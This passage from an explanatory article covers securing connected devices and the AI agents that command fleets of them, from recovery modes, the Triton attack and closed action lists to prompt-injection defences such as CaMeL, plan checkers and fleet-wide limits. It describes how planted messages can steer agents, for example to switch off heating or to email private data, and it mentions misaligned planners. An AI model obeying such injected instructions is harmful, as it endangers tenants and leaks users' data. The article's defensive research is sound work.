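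Expiry doesn't help when a command has damaged the device's software. The device then needs a *recovery mode*, a small program in permanent memory that can reinstall a working version. Many phones and routers have something similar. Some devices also keep two copies of their main software, so that an update replaces only one and the device goes back to the other if the new version won't start. This protects against a faulty update but not against an intruder who can overwrite both copies, so remote commands must not be able to change the recovery program.

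Owners must also be able to use the recovery mode. A factory reset could fully restore Viasat's modems, but the company still shipped nearly 30,000 new ones. A button that a customer can hold for ten seconds is better than a procedure that needs an engineer. The restored software may be old and contain the flaw that let the intruder in, so the device should install the latest security fixes before it accepts commands again.

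### Why safety controllers must be separate

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Controllers of this type shut the process down when they detect dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure, while other systems run the plant from day to day. The intruders installed malware, now known as Triton, that could reprogram the controllers. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, which led to the discovery of the attack. The security company FireEye concluded that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident.

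The plant had separate safety controllers, but the intruders could reach them through the network. The controllers also had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but the switch was set to allow it. If the intruders had remained unnoticed, they could have disabled this protection and then made the process dangerous.

Suppose a building's heating control fails dangerously once in 100 years, and its interlock fails to act once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, they fail together about once in 100,000 years. But the interlock adds almost no protection against an intruder who can switch off both through the same login. Neither the building operator's agent nor the management system it uses should therefore have access to the minimum temperature setting.

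### A closed list of permitted actions

Interlocks protect against anyone who gains command, but they allow everything within their limits. An operator can restrict its own agent much further. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise companies to deploy agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and control their privileges strictly.

An operator can also give the agent a closed list of permitted actions. Ordinary code compares each request with the list before passing it to a device. The building operator might let its agent set any office between 16°C and 23°C, but give it no "off" command. A planted message can change what the agent requests, but it can't change the result of checking whether a number is below 16. The check also limits what misaligned and mistaken agents can do. However, it would still let the agent set an office to 16°C while somebody ill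 is working there.

Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues tested a design of this kind, called ASPO, in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026). It is meant for the gateways that connect IoT devices to a wider network. When an attack arrives, AI agents choose from a list of ten defensive measures, such as blocking certain senders or dividing the network into sections. Ordinary code then checks that the measures are on the list, don't conflict, come in the right order and fit the gateway's limited computing power. If the plan fails these checks, the gateway falls back on a simple measure such as a rate limit.

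The test used recorded attack traffic on ten Raspberry Pi computers. The code rejected 496 of 500 plans in one run and 995 of 1,000 in another. Jamshidi and colleagues regard this as proper enforcement of the constraints, and it does show that the AI agents couldn't get an invalid plan past the code. But the fallback ran more than 99% of the time, so the AI added very little. The paper gives reasons for only 22 of the 496 rejections and 40 of the 995. It also reports that the code approved 63% of plans with two measures in the larger run, which is hard to reconcile with only five approvals in total.

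The experiment didn't measure how many attacks the gateways stopped or how much legitimate traffic they blocked. A typical decision took over 22 seconds, which is acceptable for heating but slow for a flood that may last 35 seconds. ASPO is therefore better evidence for putting a hard boundary around an agent than for this particular pairing of agent and boundary. If the boundary code rejects nearly every plan, an operator would be tempted to loosen its limits.

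### Separating instructions from data

A closed list doesn't stop an outsider from choosing among the permitted actions. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose the building operator asks its agent to set each office to the temperature its tenant requests, between 16°C and 23°C. With CaMeL, the task would run in three steps:

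1. A planning model sees the operator's request and the list of tools, but none of the tenants' messages. It writes a short program that reads each message, extracts a temperature, checks the range and adjusts the sender's own office.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads each message and returns a number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of which values came from messages. It can enforce rules about them, for example that a message may determine a temperature but never which building to change.

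If a message contains an order to turn off all forty blocks, the second model might return a wrong number, but the program has no step that turns off a block. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, the protected agent completed 77% of tasks, and an unprotected agent completed 84%.

The design works only when the planner can write the program before anyone reads the data, so it can't handle a request such as "do whatever the engineer's email asks". It also doesn't protect against a misaligned planner, or one that picks the wrong forty buildings, because the software carries out the planner's program as written. If that program turns off a block's heating whenever a tenant reports a leak, a false report will also turn it off, because the design can't detect lies.

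*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that operators shouldn't depend on the model to resist attacks. It predicts that three mechanisms would prevent a large fraction of attacks: separating instructions from data, giving agents only the permissions they need, and tracking where information flows. CaMeL combines parts of all three.

### How CaMeL has fared since

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a gap in CaMeL's protection when several agents work together. They applied CaMeL separately to an agent that read a database, one that sent notifications and one that coordinated the other two. The coordinator's planner never saw the database text, but the coordinator put a summary of that text into its instructions to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner trusted all of those instructions, including an attacker's planted request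 to email private data to an outsider.

The researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents in separate channels, and making the software refuse any instruction that contains outside data. They tested this on five models, with 949 attack cases for each. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. GPT-5.5, one of the five models, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The zero success rate with separate channels needs some caution, because the test didn't include attackers who adapt to the defence.

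The protection reduced task completion more on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL on each agent cut the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the separate channels cut it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The losses may therefore shrink as models get better at writing plans.

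Most of the failures occurred because the agent discovered it needed an extra step only after reading some data, when the plan was already fixed. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for something similar, and the program used it. A fleet agent could make a serious mistake this way, such as using one building's temperatures to set the heating in another. The operator can reduce that risk by making the program check that each reading comes from the building it is about to command.

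Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more of their ability to complete tasks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a long program in advance with branches for many possible situations. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent had completed, the protected version completed 57% with five attempts and 28% with one. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens. Five attempts is generous for an agent that controls heating, because a failed attempt may already have changed something.

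Foerster and colleagues also showed that misleading on-screen content could steer an agent into the wrong branch of its own plan, as with the false leak report. A fleet agent may fare better than one that operates a screen, because a management system offers a fixed set of commands with clear meanings. That makes plans easier to write in advance and rules easier to enforce.

The software that enforces CaMeL's rules also has weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's plans use a form of Python too flexible for strong guarantees about where data goes, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current software can miss some indirect influences of untrusted data.

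### Checking a whole plan

Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm in sequence. Patel describes a robot that puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and is later told to throw the box away. Discarding a box is normally fine, so a checker that looks only at the last instruction would approve it.

The plan checker *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) is meant to catch such cases with a language model instead of fixed rules. It goes through a household robot's plan one action at a time, ignores objects the plan doesn't use, and keeps a record of where the others are and what has happened to them. It then asks the model whether the next action would do harm. The researchers tested it on ordinary household plans and on versions to which they had added harmful actions, sometimes several steps apart.

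The PROTEA paper compares its method with showing a model the whole plan at once. In the table, *precision* is the share of alarms that were justified, and *recall* is the share of harmful plans that the checker caught.

| Model used as the checker | Whole plan at once | PROTEA, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Precision 90.2%, recall 94.0% | Precision 80.7%, recall 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Precision 96.3%, recall 85.5% | Precision 75.4%, recall 85.6% |
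| Grok-3-mini | Precision 92.9%, recall 95.5% | Precision 68.9%, recall 94.6% |

With these models, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as checking each plan as a whole, but it raised more false alarms. Some of these occurred because a robot walked towards a bin or turned on a second light. PROTEA did help weaker models such as Phi-4, which caught only about half of the harmful plans when checking each one as a whole. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better with either method.

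Altaweel and colleagues didn't report how many tasks the checks kept the robot from finishing, but each false alarm stops a harmless task. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where almost every plan is harmless. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful, and a checker catches 90% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 plans, it would stop about 500 harmless ones and, most likely, the single harmful one. Staff who review 500 false alarms may approve the harmful plan out of habit.

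*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks whole plans without relying on a model's judgement. CaMeL normally checks each command when the agent sends it, which makes it hard to express a rule such as "every incident must be closed before the agent finishes". CaMeLoT turns the agent's program into a map of everything it could do, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planner must revise the program before any command goes out. The building operator could use this to require every path that turns off a block's heating to turn it back on. The map simplifies loops, so the tool sometimes rejects a safe program.

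### Harm that no single command reveals

PROTEA and CaMeLoT look at one robot's plan or one agent's program. A fleet can do harm even when every command and every program is acceptable. Suppose the operator's code allows any temperature from 16°C to 23°C. At six on a cold morning, the agent sets all 10,000 thermostats to 21°C, and 10,000 heaters of 2 kilowatts each add 20 megawatts of demand at once. The code and the interlocks allow this because they check each command separately, without adding up the total demand.

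A fleet-wide limit would have to measure several things:

- the combined physical effect, in kilowatts for heaters or blocked lanes for cars, because 100 large heaters can matter more than 1,000 small ones;
- when the devices will act, and not only when the commands go out;
- the total across all agents and cells, because ten agents that each stay below 2 megawatts can still add up to 20;
- how far the devices have moved from their normal state, since an agent that lowers the temperature by half a degree a day takes it down 15 degrees in a month;
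- the spare capacity of whatever the devices share, which changes with the weather and the time of day.

With a limit of 2 megawatts a minute, the system could start 1,000 of the heaters each minute, and all 10,000 would be on after ten minutes. The limit would also have to cover switching off, but with a different measure, because the risk of frozen pipes depends more on the number of unheated blocks than on the change in electricity demand.

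The agent shouldn't be able to change the limit or supply the figures used to enforce it. Meters on the buildings would give better figures than the agent's log, which records what it ordered but not what the heaters did. The software that enforces the limit also needs protection from an intruder who controls the ordinary management system, as Triton showed.

Even a good limit covers only one company's fleet. Ten companies could each stay within their limits and still overload the grid together, and only the grid company would see the total. Devices can help by measuring the grid's frequency at their own sockets. A heater that detects a drop can switch off for a few minutes. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested this in 2006 and 2007 on about 200 clothes dryers and water heaters in homes. The method needs no central command and works whichever company's agent caused the problem,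 but the heaters have to come back on at different times.

### What the law and official guidance require

Since 29 April 2024, UK law has required makers of consumer connected products to give each unit its own password or let the owner set one. They must also provide a contact for people who find security flaws and state how long the product will receive security updates. The law would have removed the shared passwords that Mirai relied on, but it wouldn't have prevented the flaw in DJI's servers, which didn't involve passwords.

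The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers most products that connect to a device or network, including the maker's online service if the product needs it to work. Cars and medical devices come under separate rules. Under the act as adopted in 2024, makers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product since 11 September 2026. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to:

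- sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws;
- prevent unauthorised access;
- let users reset a product to its original state;
- fix flaws without delay and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

These duties would apply to a missing ownership check like Shark's. The right to a reset comes close to requiring a recovery mode, though the act doesn't explicitly require the reset to work after an intruder has overwritten the device's software. The act also requires products to limit the harm they do to services provided by other devices and networks. This requirement addresses botnet floods more directly than it addresses a surge in electricity demand.

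CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025, covers AI agents in industrial plants and infrastructure. Operational technology means the systems that control physical processes, such as those in a dam or a power plant. The guidance states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because it may be unreliable or invent information. It also says that operators usually use predictive models close to the machinery and language models mostly in the business offices.

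CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They recommend training people to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses. This is good advice for the building operator too, since caretakers need to be able to work the heating manually in a frost, but it is only guidance and companies can ignore it.

None of these three measures caps how many devices one authority may command. The rate limits on Britain's smart meters come closer to a cap, but each energy company declares its own. The proposed British rules for companies that remotely control 300 megawatts or more would impose security duties without limiting the companies' size. A heating company that meets all these requirements could still give one agent command of every heater it has sold.
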